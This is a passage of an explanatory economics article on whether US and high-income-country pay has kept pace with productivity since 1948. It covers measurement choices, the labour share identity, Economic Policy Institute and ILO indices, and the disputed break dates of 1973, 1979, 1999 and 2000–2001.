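# Productivity and Wages Since the Mid-Twentieth Century: Were the Gains Passed On to Workers?

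## What productivity, pay and the labour share measure

Labour productivity is the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces per hour of work. Over the long run it limits how far pay can rise, because a country that produces no more per hour can raise wages only by giving workers a larger share of the same output. In the United States, an hour of work produced about four times as much in early 2026 as in 1948, according to *The Productivity–Pay Gap*, a regularly updated comparison from the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank. Economists have argued for decades about whether workers got their part of that increase, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. For example, pay in the middle of the American distribution has lagged productivity since 1973, while the average pay of all workers began to lag only around 2000, according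 to *Productivity and Pay* (Stansbury and Summers, 2017).

### Output per hour, gross and net

The official American productivity figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Office of Productivity and Technology, which divides real output (output adjusted for price changes) by hours worked. For the economy's large sectors, output means value added, which is what firms sell minus the energy, materials and services they bought in to make it. The hours include those of the self-employed and unpaid family workers. They also include coffee breaks but exclude paid holidays, which the Bureau treats as a benefit.

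Output per hour rises when workers become more skilled, but also when managers organise the work better, technology improves, or each worker has more machinery to use. The ratio therefore doesn't isolate what workers contribute.

The Bureau's most quoted series covers the nonfarm business sector, about three quarters of the economy. It leaves out general government and nonprofit institutions because statisticians estimate their output mostly from staff pay, a method that builds in little or no productivity growth. The Economic Policy Institute prefers to measure the total economy, including government, because it wants to compare typical pay with the income that everyone's work generates.

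Gross productivity counts everything produced, including machines and software that replace worn-out ones. Net productivity subtracts this depreciation. Michael Giandrea and Shawn Sprague, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the U.S. labor share* (2017), suggest using net output to study how far workers share in what is available to consume, and gross output to study whether compensation tracks productivity. Depreciation has taken a growing part of output in recent decades, so the shortfall in pay looks larger against gross productivity than against net.

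### Whose pay, and which parts of it

Wages and salaries are the cash part of pay. Compensation also includes benefits such as health insurance and the employer's contributions to pensions and social insurance. In the United States, wages and salaries fell from 89.4% of compensation in 1970 to 80.9% in 2006, according to *Did Wages Reflect Growth in Productivity?* (Feldstein, 2008). Comparing productivity with wages alone therefore shows a gap that is partly due to health insurance premiums. Employers pay these premiums as part of compensation, though employees may not feel a more expensive insurance plan as a raise.

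Average pay is total compensation divided by total hours, including those of top executives. To measure typical pay, the Economic Strategy Group's *The Link Between Wages and Productivity Is Strong* (2019) recommends the median, the wage that half of workers earn more than and half earn less than. The usual alternative is the average for production and nonsupervisory workers, the roughly 80% of private-sector employees who are not managers or supervisors. Researchers use it because the data go back to the 1940s, while data on median compensation start in 1973.

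Average pay for production and nonsupervisory workers is an imperfect stand-in for median pay. Because it is a mean, changes in pay for the group's highest or lowest earners can move it. It is also well above the median. In the figures Stansbury and Summers use, it was $26.61 an hour in 2015, compared with $22.04 for the median. They also point to evidence that many service firms leave out salaried staff who supervise nobody when they fill in the survey behind the series. Even so, the two measures moved similarly between 1973 and 2016, except in the 1980s, when production and nonsupervisory pay fell considerably more.

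Some economists object to comparing typical pay with productivity. Productivity is an average over all hours worked, and Mankiw (2006), in *How are wages and productivity related?*, argued that it should be compared with average pay, because productivity may grow at different rates for different kinds of worker. This objection is fair when the aim is to test a theory of wages, but weaker when the aim is to find out whether growth reached the middle of the workforce, which is what most people want to know.

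### Two ways to take out inflation

Consumer prices cover what households buy, while output prices cover what the economy produces. The two baskets overlap, but households also buy imports, and domestic firms also produce investment goods, which households do not buy. In Mankiw's example, a jump in the price of imported oil raises consumer prices relative to output prices. Pay adjusted for consumer prices then falls behind productivity, even though employers have not changed how they divide what they produce.

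Computers have had a similar effect over a longer period. Fleck, Glaser and Sprague (2011), in *The compensation-productivity gap*, note that since the 1990s computers have made up a larger share of business output than of household purchases, so their falling prices have held down output prices more than consumer prices.

The computer industry shows most clearly how much the choice of price index can matter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compared pay and productivity in 183 American industries between 1987 and 2015, and found that output per hour in computer manufacturing grew by 16.0% a year. The amount of consumer goods and services that an hour's compensation there could buy fell by 3.4% a year, while the amount of the industry's own output it could buy rose by 14.0% a year. For the same pay to give both figures, computer prices must have fallen by about 15% a year relative to consumer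 prices.

Each price index has a valid use. Feldstein insists on output prices for testing whether pay follows productivity, because an employer deciding whether a worker is worth the money looks at the price of the product. He accepts consumer prices for measuring living standards. He objects most to using one index for pay and another for productivity, then treating the whole gap as a failure of pay to follow. The Economic Policy Institute's *Growing inequalities, reflecting growing employer power, have generated a productivity–pay gap*, from the opposite side of the debate, avoids this problem by adjusting both pay and productivity with consumer prices.

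### The labour share identity

The labour share is total compensation divided by the value of output, both in current dollars. Write $W$ for total compensation, $Q$ for the quantity of output, $P$ for the index of output prices and $H$ for hours worked. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by hours and rearranging gives

$$\text{labour share} = \frac{W}{PQ} = \frac{(W/H)/P}{Q/H}.$$

The numerator of the last fraction is real average compensation per hour, in output prices, and the denominator is labour productivity. Average pay grows at the same rate as productivity exactly when the labour share is constant, more slowly when the share falls, and faster when it rises. This follows from arithmetic under any theory of wages. Hours appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, so a shorter working week cannot by itself make pay and productivity diverge.

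To put pay into consumer prices, call that index $C$ and multiply through:

$$\frac{W/H}{C} = \text{labour share} \times \frac{Q}{H} \times \frac{P}{C}.$$

Average pay, adjusted for consumer prices, can fall behind productivity only if the labour share falls or consumer prices rise faster than output prices. Fleck and colleagues call these relationships "definitional rather than causal", so even when a falling labour share accounts for the gap, the cause of that fall still has to be explained.

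A hypothetical economy illustrates the identity. Between two years, its output per hour doubles, while total hours worked and output prices stay the same.

| | First year | Later year, constant share | Later year, falling share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | $50 | $100 | $100 |
| Average compensation per hour | $30 | $60 | $54 |
| Labour share | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| Growth in average pay | | 100% | 80% |

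In the middle column, average pay doubles along with productivity. If consumer prices rose by 20% while output prices did not change, the $60 would buy only what $50 bought before, and average pay adjusted for consumer prices would be up by 67%. If instead most of the raises went to high earners, median pay might rise by 50%, from $24 to $36. The labour share would stay at 60% in both cases. It cannot reflect the second change because it adds the chief executive's compensation to the cleaner's.

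Depreciation affects the productivity side of the comparison. Suppose it takes $5 of the first year's $50 and $15 of the later $100. Net productivity then rises 89%, from $45 to $85, while average pay doubles. Labour's share of gross output stays constant, but its share of net output rises from 67% to 71%. A labour share is therefore ambiguous unless it is identified as a share of gross or net output.

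### Why economists expected pay to follow productivity

The identity holds whatever the labour share is. Economists expected the share to stay constant because of a theory of hiring and an apparent regularity in the data.

The theory starts with the marginal product of labour, the extra output a firm gets from one more hour of work while its buildings and machines stay the same. In Mankiw's textbook example of a bakery, each additional worker adds fewer loaves than the one before because more people are sharing the same ovens. If an hour of labour costs the equivalent of ten loaves, the bakery keeps hiring as long as another hour adds more than ten. When many firms compete for workers, a wage below the marginal product leads them to hire more, which raises the wage and lowers the marginal product until the two are equal. A wage above the marginal product leads to layoffs, which lower the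 wage and raise the marginal product. In dollars, the competitive wage equals the marginal product times the price of the product.

Statisticians measure the average product, however, and not the marginal one. To get from one to the other economists need an assumption about technology, and the standard choice is the Cobb-Douglas production function. With $K$ for capital and $A$ for the state of technology,

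$$Q = A K^{a} H^{1-a}, \qquad \text{marginal product of labour} = (1-a)\,\frac{Q}{H}.$$

If $a$ is 0.4, an extra hour of work adds 60% of what the average hour produces, regardless of the amount of capital or the level of technology. A competitive wage is then 60% of productivity and grows at the same rate, so the labour share stays at 60%.

Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas fitted this formula to American data in the 1920s and got exponents of 0.75 for labour and 0.25 for capital. These were very close to labour's and capital's actual shares of income. *The Estimation of the Cobb-Douglas Function* describes how economists took the match as support for the marginal product theory, though the formula also met with great hostility. In 1939 John Maynard Keynes called the stability of labour's share "one of the most surprising, yet best-established, facts" in economic statistics.

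The assumption that labour's share of income is constant has held up poorly. In 2006 Mankiw treated a fall in employee compensation from 58.2% to 56.8% of American income over five years as modest, and still considered the Cobb-Douglas production function, which implies a constant share, a good approximation. Karabarbounis (2024) found in *Perspectives on the Labor Share* that by 2022 the American labour share was at its lowest since the Great Depression.

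A falling labour share does not by itself refute the theory of hiring, because Cobb-Douglas is a special case in which the elasticity of substitution is exactly one. This elasticity measures how readily firms replace workers with machines. It is the percentage by which they raise capital per hour of labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. If the elasticity is some other constant $\sigma$ and technology is fixed, the marginal product of labour is proportional to $(Q/H)^{1/\sigma}$.

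Suppose $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 1.25, an estimate that Equitable Growth's *Technology and the decline in the U.S. labor share of income* describes as high by the standards of earlier work. If firms add enough machinery to raise output per hour by 10%, the marginal product of labour rises by only 7.9%. Pay then lags productivity even though workers still earn their full marginal product, and a labour share of 60% falls to 58.9%. If $\sigma$ were 0.8, the same 10% rise in output per hour would raise pay by 12.7%, and the labour share would increase.

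If employers had enough power to pay workers only a steady 80% of their marginal product, the labour share would still be constant under Cobb-Douglas, and pay would still track productivity. A constant or falling labour share is therefore weak evidence about whether labour markets are competitive.

### Divergence and delinkage

Pay and productivity diverge when productivity grows by more than pay over some period. It is tempting to conclude that higher productivity no longer does workers any good, but that is a separate claim. Stansbury and Summers call it delinkage: faster productivity growth no longer brings faster pay growth, other things equal. They write the relationship as

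$$\text{pay growth} = c + \beta \times \text{productivity growth}.$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is one under full linkage, when an extra percentage point of productivity growth brings an extra point of pay growth, and zero under full delinkage, when it brings none. The constant $c$ stands for everything else that pushes pay up or down, such as weaker unions or more competition from imports.

Here are two invented histories in which productivity grows by 1% a year for a decade and then by 3% a year for another.

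| | Growth per year, first decade | Growth per year, second decade | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 1% | 3% | 48% |
| Pay, fully linked | 0% | 2% | 22% |
| Pay, fully delinked | 1% | 1% | 22% |

On a chart of the whole period, pay ends equally far below productivity in both histories, so only the changes in growth rates within the period distinguish them. In the linked history $\beta$ is one, so when productivity growth rises, pay growth rises by just as much, but some other force takes a percentage point off pay growth every year. In the delinked history pay grows at 1% whatever productivity does. A policy that raised productivity growth would therefore help workers only in the linked history.

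Pay and productivity can also rise together without being linked. If pay had grown by a steady 2% a year regardless of productivity, it would still have finished 49% up, level with productivity. So neither the joint rise of American pay and productivity in the decades after the Second World War nor the later gap between them is enough to show whether the two are linked.

Estimates of $\beta$ need to allow for the lag between productivity and pay. Feldstein points out that productivity and profits jump as an economy leaves a recession, because firms get more out of the staff they had kept, and pay catches up only later. Comparing pay and productivity within a single year will therefore make the link between them look weaker than it is.

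## The United States record from 1948 to 2026

### Typical pay since 1948

The Economic Policy Institute's *The widening productivity-pay gap* tracks productivity and typical pay quarterly, with both set at 100 in the first quarter of 1948. It measures productivity as net output per hour in the whole economy, and typical pay as the hourly compensation of production and nonsupervisory workers in the private sector, adjusted for consumer prices. The payroll survey behind the wage figures does not collect data on benefits, so the Institute adds them from the national accounts, which cover all employees. If benefits have grown faster for managers than for nonsupervisory workers, the index somewhat overstates typical pay.

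| Quarter | Net productivity | Typical pay | Pay relative to productivity (1948 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 Q1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100 |
| 1961 Q1 | 146.6 | 147.6 | 101 |
| 1973 Q1 | 214.8 | 193.8 | 90 |
| 1979 Q1 | 221.7 | 195.1 | 88 |
| 1996 Q4 | 258.9 | 187.9 | 73 |
| 2002 Q4 | 292.4 | 209.1 | 72 |
| 2013 Q4 | 347.0 | 224.0 | 65 |
| 2019 Q4 | 374.1 | 240.0 | 64 |
| 2026 Q1 | 419.3 | 254.2 | 61 |
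| 2026 Q3 | 424.8 | 253.8 | 60 |

The 60 in the last row means that typical pay is 40% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as productivity since 1948. Typical workers would need a 67% raise to catch up. The 60 is not the percentage of output that workers receive.

Pay and productivity rose roughly together before 1973, at 2.7% and 3.1% a year, but by then pay was already 10% behind. Pay was ahead at first, with an index of 110.3 at the end of 1949 compared with 104.7 for productivity, and it was last ahead in early 1961. Over the next five years productivity rose 22% and pay 12%, which accounts for most of the 1973 shortfall.

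The Institute dates the split to 1979. Between 1973 and 1979, productivity rose 3.2% and pay 0.7%, so the gap widened only a little. Since 1979, productivity has risen 92% and typical pay 30%.

Typical pay fell for much of that time. It peaked at 195.4 in late 1978, fell to 183.8 by the end of 1990, and did not pass its 1978 peak until late 1998. Over those twenty years, productivity rose 21%.

Both the gap and slower productivity growth made raises smaller. Productivity growth fell from 3.1% a year before 1973 to 1.4% a year since 1979, while growth in typical pay fell from 2.7% to 0.6%. Arithmetically, the productivity slowdown accounts for about 1.7 points of that 2.1-point drop. Even if typical pay had matched productivity exactly after 1979, it would have grown only half as fast as in the postwar decades.

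### When pay kept up

The gap between productivity and typical pay has widened unevenly. Pay nearly kept up from late 1996 to late 2002, when it rose 11.3% and productivity rose 12.9%, and again from late 2013 to late 2019, when the increases were 7.1% and 7.8%. Nearly all of the widening since 1979 happened outside these two periods. In the 1980s and early 1990s pay fell while productivity kept growing, and between 2002 and 2013 pay rose 7% while productivity rose 19%.

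The late 1990s look better or worse depending on the quarters chosen. Between the end of 1995 and the end of 2000, pay rose 6.5% and productivity 9.3%, so pay clearly lagged, though it kept up much better than in the years before. Unemployment fell to 4% or lower during both good periods, so a shortage of workers is an obvious possible cause.

Some jumps in the pay series come mostly from falling prices rather than raises. Typical real pay rose 5.4% between the third quarter of 2008 and the first quarter of 2009, during the financial crisis. A collapse in oil prices had lowered consumer prices, so the same wages bought more.

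In the second quarter of 2020, as the pandemic put millions of people out of work, typical pay rose 5.3%, the largest quarterly increase in the index. Many of those who lost their jobs had worked in restaurants, hotels and shops, where pay is low, so the average rose when they dropped out of it.

Suppose four workers earn $15 an hour and six earn $40, for an average of $30. If two of the low-paid workers lose their jobs, the average rises to $33.75 even though nobody got a raise. Productivity can jump for the same reason when jobs with low output per hour disappear.

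The effect reversed as people returned to work. Unit labour costs, meaning compensation per unit of output, rose at an annual rate of 8.5% in the second quarter of 2020, then fell at a rate of 8.9% in the third. investingLive's *US Q3 prelim nonfarm productivity +4.9% vs +5.6% expected* (2020) attributed the reversal to the return of furloughed low-wage workers, and judged that nobody could separate signal from noise in the series at that point.

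By mid-2022 typical pay had fallen from 253.7 to 242.0, partly because of the returning workers and partly because prices were rising faster than wages. Measured growth in recent years therefore depends unusually heavily on the starting point. Typical pay has not grown at all in the six years since the second quarter of 2020, but it has grown by just under 6% since the end of 2019, against 13.6% for productivity. The end of 2019 is the better starting point because it came before the distortion.

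### Median and average pay

Stansbury and Summers estimate that median compensation grew 11% between 1973 and 2016, while productivity grew 75%. In the Economic Policy Institute's index, compensation for production and nonsupervisory workers grew 21% over the same years, and productivity grew 67%.

One estimate of the growth in typical pay is almost twice the other. The difference probably comes mostly from how each source adjusts for inflation and depreciation, and less from whose pay it measures, since Stansbury and Summers found that the two kinds of typical pay moved in much the same way. By either estimate, typical pay grew less than a third as much as productivity.

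The figures for average pay come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Because the income of self-employed people mixes pay for their work with profit from their business, the Bureau assumes that they earn the same hourly pay as employees in the same sector.

For the business sector, which is nonfarm business plus farms, the release allows a comparison of average pay with productivity under both kinds of price index. Between 2017 and the second quarter of 2026:

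| Business sector | Total growth since 2017 |
|---|---|
| Output per hour | 20.2% |
| Average hourly compensation, in dollars | 49.1% |
| Average hourly compensation, adjusted for consumer prices | 9.5% |
| Average hourly compensation, adjusted for output prices | 12.5% |

Adjusted for consumer prices, average pay grew a little less than half as much as productivity. Somewhat over a quarter of the gap arose because consumer prices rose faster than output prices, and the rest came from a fall in the labour share. The Bureau's average includes high earners, so the recent lag in pay is not only due to their pay growing faster than that of middle earners.

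### The labour share

The Bureau's labour share for nonfarm business peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960. Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54% and 57%, according to the chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026), and in the first quarter of 2026 it was 53.7%. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by New York Fed economists, describes a much-studied drop in the 2000s and another sharp one after the pandemic.

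The fall in the labour share from 66.2% to 53.7% left average pay, in output prices, 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept up with productivity. Over the same 65 years, typical pay in the Economic Policy Institute's index fell 40% behind productivity. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Institute uses consumer prices, net productivity and data for the whole economy, and because starting in 1960, when the labour share peaked, makes the loss in average pay look as large as possible. Even so, the fall in the labour share can explain only roughly half of the shortfall in typical pay, and much less if the comparison starts in a more ordinary year.

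Headlines about record lows need some care because the Bureau keeps revising the series. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a share of 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the data began in 1947. Indeed Hiring Lab later reported the first estimate for early 2026, 54.1%, as the lowest on record. Both reports can be right only if the Bureau had raised its figure for 2025 in between. The Bureau then lowered its early 2026 estimate to 53.7%. GDN Online reported a first estimate of 52.9% for the second quarter, and the Bureau's September release revised it to 52.8%.

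Revisions of a few tenths of a point hardly matter over six decades, but differences between releases can grow over the years. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) compares the 52.8% with 63.9% for the first quarter of 2000, a figure the Bureau published in 2017. This comparison suggests a fall of 11 points. The direction is surely right, but the size is unreliable because nine years of revisions separate the two figures. Taking both figures from the same release avoids the problem. Revisions will not settle the separate dispute over how to count the income of the self-employed.

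Productivity figures are also revised. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its count of hours worked for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025, but did not revise output. Together with fourth-quarter growth, this revision raised average productivity growth since the end of 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. By September the figure was 2.1%. Hours cancel out of the labour share, so such a revision barely affects it.

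### What happened in 2026

The labour share fell by almost a full point in the second quarter of 2026, which is a lot for three months. Output per hour in nonfarm business rose at an annual rate of only 1.4% that quarter, so rapid productivity growth does not explain the fall.

Rising prices accounted for most of the fall in the labour share, which equals unit labour costs (the cost of labour per unit of output) divided by the price of output. In the business sector, unit labour costs rose 1.4% over the year to the second quarter, while output prices rose 4.7%. Profits, interest, depreciation and other non-labour payments rose 8.8% per unit of output.

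Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, described inflation-adjusted pay to Fortune (2026) as "flat to slight contraction" after a spring and summer of rising oil prices. Corporate profits reached a record 14.9% of GDP. Some of the second-quarter fall in the labour share may reverse if prices settle and wages catch up. But oil does not explain the whole decline, because the share was already at a record low in the first quarter. Phillips also quotes the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who finds that the return on capital in nonfinancial corporations rose after the pandemic and has stayed at the higher level.

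The labour share probably fell again in the third quarter, since it would have held up only if output prices fell at least as fast as unit labour costs. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the Bureau's first estimates, which show productivity growing 3.6% and unit labour costs falling 0.7% at annual rates.

A broader measure has also fallen. Employees' compensation was down to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 with a figure below half. This figure is lower than the Bureau's 52.8% mainly because it covers the whole economy, including the rental value of owner-occupied homes, and counts none of the self-employed's income as pay for labour. The gap between the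 two figures therefore does not represent a three-point fall in one quarter.

The latest annual changes in productivity and pay also come from several series:

| Measure | Period | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity, nonfarm business | to Q3 2026 | +2.1% |
| Net productivity, whole economy | to Q3 2026 | +2.0% |
| Average compensation, nonfarm business, in consumer prices | to Q2 2026 | −0.1% |
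| Typical compensation, in consumer prices | to Q3 2026 | +0.4% |
| Private-sector wages and salaries, in consumer prices | to September 2026 | −0.6% |

The first figure is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and the last is from its *Employment Cost Index* (2026). The index tracks what employers pay for a fixed mix of occupations and industries, so a worker who moves from a shop to a better-paid warehouse job does not raise it. It therefore largely avoids the kind of distortion seen in the 2020 averages.

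Before adjusting for inflation, private-sector wages rose 3.1% over the year and benefits rose 3.9%, which raised total compensation by 3.4%. Inflation was about 3.7%, so total compensation lost around 0.3% of its purchasing power, less than wages alone lost. Union members' wages rose 4.3%, faster than inflation, while other workers' wages rose 3.0%.

These pay figures differ only slightly, and it would be unwise to make much of whether typical pay rose by 0.4% or fell a little. All are well below productivity growth of 2%. One year is also too short to establish much, particularly a year with an oil shock.

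The last few years together are more informative. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* estimates that trend productivity growth in nonfarm business was 2.5%, the strongest since the revival of 1997 to 2005. Daco thinks the gains largely predate the AI boom. Typical pay nearly kept pace with productivity for about the first six years of the earlier revival, but it has not this time. Between the third quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2026, net productivity rose 9.3% and typical pay rose 4.9%, even though pay started from a low point after the inflation of 2021 and 2022.

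## Why 1999 is cited as the break, and how it compares with 1973, 1979 and 2001

The 1999 date comes from a chart of productivity and average wages in high-income countries, published regularly by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. The chart sets both measures at 100 in 1999, so the lines start together and then separate, and readers can easily mistake the starting year for the year the link broke. UN Geneva's *Wages are recovering after negative shift in 2022, says UN labour agency* (2024) reports that productivity had risen 29% and real wages 15% by 2024. American data on typical pay show no distinctive break in 1999.

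### The ILO's index

The 1999 start date goes back at least to the ILO's *Global Wage Report 2012/13*, which found that productivity in developed economies had risen more than twice as much as wages between 1999 and 2011. A note under the chart in the ILO's *Global Wage Report 2016/17* (2016) attributes the choice of year to "reasons of data availability". The ILO does not present 1999 as the start of the gap, since the same chapter mentions that wages had lagged productivity since the early 1980s in several large economies, including Germany, Japan and the United States.

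Productivity in the chart is GDP per worker, and pay is the average gross monthly wage, adjusted for consumer prices. The ILO's *Global Wage Report 2022–23* (2022) weights each of 52 high-income countries by its population, so the United States has more influence than any other country and Iceland has almost none. The chart therefore describes high-income countries as a group, and a typical one may look quite different.

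The gap has grown from about 10 percentage points in 2015 to 12.6 in 2022 and 14 in 2024. These figures come from different editions, and the earliest covered only 36 economies. Even editions with the same number of countries aren't fully consistent. Job Market Monitor's *Global Wage Report 2018/19* (2018) gives productivity growth of 17% between 1999 and 2017. To reach 29% by 2024, productivity would have had to grow by 1.4% a year after 2017, compared with an average of 0.9% before, so revised data probably account for part of the increase. No 2026–27 edition appears to have been published by early December 2026.

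A gap of 14 points means wages in 2024 were 11% lower than if they had kept up with productivity since 1999. Some of that shortfall comes from the way the ILO measures it. Gross wages leave out employers' social contributions, GDP includes depreciation, and consumer prices can rise faster than output prices. Each can make pay appear to lag even when labour's share of net income is steady.

UN Geneva dates the widening of the gap between productivity and wages mainly to 1999–2006, the financial crisis of 2008–09 and the pandemic. ILO data fit the first period, since the labour share fell in 31 of 39 mostly European countries between 2002 and 2007. The crisis is harder to explain because the labour share rose in 30 of those 39 countries between 2007 and 2010. It usually rises in a downturn because profits fall faster than wages.

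Higher consumer prices may explain the fall in real wages in 2008. Prices in advanced economies rose 3.4% that year, and average real wages in the G20's developed members fell 0.9%. A wage index adjusted for consumer prices reflects that loss even where employers were paying out a larger share of what they produced.

After the pandemic, inflation again cut real wages while productivity recovered. The ILO suggests that productivity rose partly because weaker firms had closed, and cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics study in which these closures could explain about two thirds of the surge in American productivity between 2020 and 2021. If so, part of the widening gap between productivity and wages came from the closures rather than from surviving firms producing more per worker and keeping the proceeds.

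### Before and after 1999

The ILO's index starts in 1999 with both productivity and wages set to 100, so the two series are equal that year by construction. If the index had started in 1985, the lines would have diverged from 1985. Determining whether anything changed in 1999 requires earlier data, which the Economic Policy Institute's index of net productivity and typical pay provides for the United States.

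| | Early 1979 to early 1999 | Early 1999 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +23.5% | +53.0% |
| Typical pay | +0.9% | +29.5% |
| Pay relative to productivity | −18% | −15% |
| Pay relative to productivity, per year | −1.0% | −0.6% |

These figures use the July 2026 update of the index, and later revisions change them by a few tenths of a point. The last row adjusts for the second period being seven years longer. Typical American pay had been falling behind for two decades before 1999, and it fell behind more slowly afterwards.

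On this index, 1999 falls in the middle of one of the two periods since 1979 when pay nearly kept up with productivity. Almost all of the widening in the gap since 1999 came after 2002.

The ILO's chart and the American index measure different kinds of pay, so they need not share a turning point. The other dates in circulation also belong to particular series:

| Date | Pay measure | Productivity measure | Prices used for pay |
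|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Median compensation, United States | Net, per hour | Consumer |
| 1979 | Production and nonsupervisory compensation, United States | Net, per hour | Consumer |
| 1999 | Average wages, high-income countries | GDP per worker | Consumer |
| 2000–2001 | Average compensation, United States | Net, per hour | Output |

### 1973 or 1979 for typical pay

The case for 1973 shares a weakness with the case for 1999. The series for median compensation begins in 1973, so it cannot show whether median pay had kept up with productivity before then. Only the series for production and nonsupervisory workers shows that typical pay had roughly kept up.

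Stansbury and Summers also tested whether the equation relating pay growth to productivity growth was the same before and after 1973. For production and nonsupervisory workers, the equation differed significantly at the 0.1% level, meaning that a difference that large would turn up in fewer than one in a thousand samples if nothing had changed.

This is good evidence that something changed around 1973, but weaker evidence that a gap opened then. The test compares a break in 1973 with no break at all, so it can't show whether 1979 would fit better. It also gave the same result for average pay, which kept up with productivity for more than 25 years afterward, so the equation can evidently change without pay falling behind.

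The Economic Policy Institute's page on the gap dated the increase from 1973 in August 2016, but now dates it from 1979. The later date suits the Institute's explanation, since it attributes the gap to policy decisions from the late 1970s onward, such as smaller and rarer increases in the minimum wage. The choice of date makes little difference to the size of the gap. Typical pay fell 33% relative to productivity between early 1973 and early 2026, and 31% if the period starts in early 1979.

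The index turns most sharply in 1982, a few years later than either date. Between early 1979 and the third quarter of 1982, through two recessions, productivity fell 3.1% and typical pay fell 3.9%, so the gap between them hardly changed. By the end of 1996, productivity had risen 20% from its 1982 level, while typical pay had risen 0.2%.

The ratio of pay to productivity alone could also justify a much earlier date for the break. From early 1961 to early 1973, typical pay fell 10% relative to productivity, or 0.9% a year, which is faster than its relative decline since 1999. Few people date the break to 1961, presumably because pay kept growing rapidly, at 2.3% a year, until 1973.

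### 2000 or 2001 for average pay

The date closest to 1999 comes from research on average pay. Robert Lawrence, an economist at the Harvard Kennedy School, compared the average compensation of all American workers with productivity. According to Slate's *Labor's Declining Share of Income* (2015), he subtracted depreciation from output and adjusted for inflation using the prices of what workers produce instead of the cost of living. On this basis, average pay did not really fall behind productivity until about 2000. Stansbury and Summers date Lawrence's break to 2001 and describe it as the point when the labour share started to fall.

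Lawrence's choices are almost the reverse of the ILO's, which probably explains why the ILO finds American wages lagging from the early 1980s while Lawrence finds them keeping up for another twenty years. Over those decades, benefits and depreciation both grew, and consumer prices rose faster than output prices. A comparison that corrects for none of these would show a gap well before the labour share of net income fell. Lawrence's version is better for measuring how income is divided between labour and capital.

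Pay could keep up with productivity and still grow slowly. Lawrence (2016), in *Does Productivity Still Determine Worker Compensation?*, puts average real compensation growth at 2.6% a year between 1947 and 1970 and at less than 1% a year since. Pay doubles in 27 years at 2.6% a year and in 70 years at 1%. Most of that slowdown came before any break around 2000, and productivity growth had slowed too.

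Even the date of Lawrence's break is open to interpretation. Dean Baker, an economist who has long argued that wage stagnation mainly reflected redistribution among workers, reads the same research as showing that average pay kept pace with productivity at least until the Great Recession began at the end of 2007. The two readings may differ only in how large a gap counts as a break, since a labour share that starts to fall in 2001 takes some years to leave average pay visibly behind.

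Statistical tests are also inconclusive for 2000. In one regression by Stansbury and Summers, the link between productivity growth and average pay growth was significantly weaker after 2000, but the difference was not significant in another that assumed unemployment affected pay in the same way throughout. Sixteen years of data is a small sample. The fall in the labour share to record lows since then is stronger evidence of a change around 2000.

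### Starting in a boom

The United States was in a boom in 1999 and 2000, which affects any comparison that starts in either year. Suppose the labour share is 62% in an ordinary year, rises to 64% in a boom, and later settles at 60%. Average pay ends up 6.3% behind productivity if the comparison starts in the boom, but 3.2% behind if it starts in the ordinary year.

The bias can also go the other way. Profits grow faster than wages in most expansions, as they did in most of the ILO's countries between 2002 and 2007, so an index that starts late in an expansion starts with a low labour share and understates the later loss. In the United States in the late 1990s, however, employers were short of workers and the labour share rose, so a comparison that starts in 2000 makes the later fall look somewhat larger than one that starts in the mid-1990s does.

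One remedy is to compare years at similar points in the business cycle. *A Rising Tide (Still) Lifts All Boats* (2016), from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, compares 1973 with 2007 and finds that average compensation grew at almost exactly the same rate as productivity. Workers received 70% of business income in 1973 and 69% in 2007. The comparison is fair and supports the view that average pay had grown almost as fast as productivity before the Great Recession, but it leaves out the following years, when labour's share was lower.

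The Manhattan Institute uses different years for typical pay. It argues that middle-class pay has not stagnated, because median hourly compensation rose 20% between 1997 and 2011 (productivity rose 35%). The starting year matters a great deal, because pay began to recover in 1997. In the Economic Policy Institute's index, typical pay rose 19% between early 1997 and early 2011, but only 15% between early 1979 and early 2011, because it fell between early 1979 and early 1997.

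Measuring that index from one business-cycle peak to the next, leaving out the brief expansion that ended in 1981, gives a steadier picture:

| Period | Productivity | Typical pay | Pay relative to productivity, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 Q1 to 1990 Q3 | +12.1% | −1.8% | −1.2% |
| 1990 Q3 to 2001 Q1 | +15.2% | +8.4% | −0.6% |
| 2001 Q1 to 2007 Q4 | +15.9% | +6.1% | −1.3% |
| 2007 Q4 to 2019 Q4 | +15.9% | +12.8% | −0.2% |
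| 2019 Q4 to 2026 Q1 (not a peak) | +11.9% | +6.2% | −0.8% |

Typical pay grew more slowly than productivity in every period, and the gap widened fastest in the 1980s and between 2001 and 2007. In the 1980s average pay still kept up with productivity on Lawrence's measure, so typical pay fell behind largely because pay grew faster at the top and consumer prices rose faster than output prices. After 2001 the falling labour share also widened the gap.

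## Splitting the gap between productivity and typical pay into its parts

Median pay can fall behind productivity because labour's share of income falls, because consumer prices rise faster than output prices, or because pay grows faster at the top than in the middle. All three have happened in the United States since 1973, and an extension of the labour share identity measures how much each contributed. Economists on both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about which parts count as a failure of pay to keep up.

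### The full identity and a worked example

As before, $H$ is hours, $W$ total compensation, $P$ the index of output prices and $C$ the index of consumer prices. Let $Q$ now be net output, and let $M$ be the median worker's hourly compensation in current dollars. Then

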